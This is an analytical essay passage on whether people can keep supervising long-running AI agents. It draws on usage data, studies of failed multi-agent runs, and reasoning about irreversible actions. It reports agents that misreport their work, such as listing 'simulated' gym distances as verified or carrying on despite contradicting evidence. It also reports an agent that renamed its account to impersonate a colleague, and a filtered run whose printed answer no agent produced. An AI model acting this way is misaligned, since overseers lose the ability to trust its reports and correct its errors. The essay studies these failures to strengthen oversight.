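People seem to get less involved as the work gets harder, even though agents are probably less reliable on harder tasks. In Anthropic's data from early 2026, humans had some involvement in 87% of the actions agents took on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that experienced users, who grant agents more independence, may also bring harder tasks.

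Part of the decline may be justified. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks Anthropic's own staff gave it doubled, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Users were also more likely to interrupt complex tasks than simple ones. But users also interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped it because they already had what they needed.

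Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This resembles the delegation in Kosoy's theorems, but her agent asks when an action might be a trap, while Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

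Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges the problem Mitchell and colleagues describe, that people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic responded with the automated review that is now the default. The supervision left to people also has to last a long time. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, whereas Mackworth's observers began to miss signals after half an hour.

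Businesses that build their own agents have been more restrictive. Pan and colleagues surveyed deployed systems and found that most ran for no more than ten steps before a human intervened. With that limit, a fault can spoil at most nine further steps before someone has a chance to notice it. But a 10,000-step project would need at least 1,000 interventions, and the reviewer would have to stay attentive through all of them.

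### Where faults enter a run

Someone who checks only the finished work may be checking long after the mistake was made. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together, mostly on research questions, and traced each failure to the earliest fault that led to it. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length.

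In 68 of the runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on this evidence. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on anyway. One agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how well it agreed with people following the same instructions. However, people had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs for another study, and Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of those runs. When the two differed, Claude usually chose an earlier step, often because a plan already contained the false assumption that a later step acted on. The early median therefore depends partly on what counts as the origin of a mistake.

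The runs were also fairly short, with a median of 33 steps for one of the two main systems and 9 for the other. Wang and colleagues cite a separate study of 1,794 coding-agent runs that also found that errors occurred early and their symptoms appeared late, so the result probably isn't limited to these systems.

### What a final check can't do

A final check can still prevent harm if the agent has only produced a draft, because the user can reject it and lose only some time. If the agent has been acting on the world, the check comes too late for anything irreversible it has done. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, 80 of them irreversible and spread evenly. If a fault enters at the 18% mark, about 66 irreversible actions follow it before the final check. A check halfway through would cut this to about 26 if the reviewer found the fault. Not all of these actions would be harmful, but the agent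 would be working from a mistake when it took them.

The final result may not reveal the damage either. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy it and start a server. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Anyone checking the result would see that the code was missing, but would have to read the record or inspect the user accounts to find the changed name.

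Sometimes the final answer has no connection to the agents' work. In 25 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then printed an answer that no agent had produced. A reviewer who saw only the answer could easily have taken it for the agents' conclusion.

Reading the record would give the reviewer a better chance, but noticing a problem is not enough to fix it. An agent or an automatic check flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, yet none of the responses fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form. Going back to an earlier point would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, because in most of the others the agents would have repeated the same faulty plan. An overseer who intervenes therefore has to find and correct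 the mistaken belief or instruction, which is harder than seeing that the run is going badly.

Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge who read the neglected evidence could have caught the fault in 74% of the runs, but they did not rerun the agents to test this. They also studied only failures, so we don't know how often successful runs contain similar warning signs, or how many false alarms such a judge would raise.

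Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and found that in both training and testing, a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as tasks get longer. Researchers have responded by scoring individual steps, which takes a human overseer far longer.

### Outrun by agents, or careful about where they are used?

The argument that agents have outrun human review is persuasive about the quality of their work. The length of the tasks they can attempt has been doubling every few months, while people read no faster and still miss many faults. If an agent takes an hour or two to finish a task that would take a person 12 hours, and fails half the time, the user can either spend much of the time saved on thorough checking or check quickly and accept a lot of bad work.

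The argument is less persuasive for irreversible errors. Anthropic found that 73% of actions appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Even if the 0.8% of actions that appeared irreversible had all been among the 27% without a human, people could have undone about 97% of the unsupervised actions. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually test a change before release and restore the old version afterwards. Users seem to have extended autonomy mainly where mistakes are easy to fix.

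But "mainly" may not be enough. If human involvement was as common for irreversible actions as for the rest, about 2 actions in every 1,000 were both irreversible and unsupervised. A run of 10,000 actions would then include roughly 20 that even a perfectly reliable overseer wouldn't check, and their safety would depend on the agent and any automatic safeguards. Anthropic published the two percentages separately, so the true figure could be anywhere from near zero to 8 per 1,000.

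The averages also hide some worrying cases. Trading cryptocurrency for profit was among the most autonomous groups of actions, and Claude gave it an average risk score of only 2.2 out of 10. A completed trade can't simply be cancelled, although a small one is unlikely to do serious harm. Other agents moved reactive chemicals in laboratories or retrieved patients' medical records. Anthropic couldn't tell which actions were simulated, or see any human review that happened later outside its systems.

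In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) review evidence up to August 2026 and find more progress in giving agents new ways to act than in verifying their work or recovering from their errors. They argue that designers should extend an agent's authority only where there is evidence that people can detect its failures and safely recover from them. A long time horizon alone is not such evidence.

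Current practice seems to meet this standard in much of software engineering, but mostly because the work was already easy to test and reverse. That gives little reason to think the same supervision would be adequate in finance or medicine. A better test would measure how often a person reviews irreversible actions, and whether that share falls as tasks get longer. Anthropic's figures show that the share for all actions falls from 87% to 67% as tasks become more complex, but they don't show whether it also falls for the few that are irreversible.
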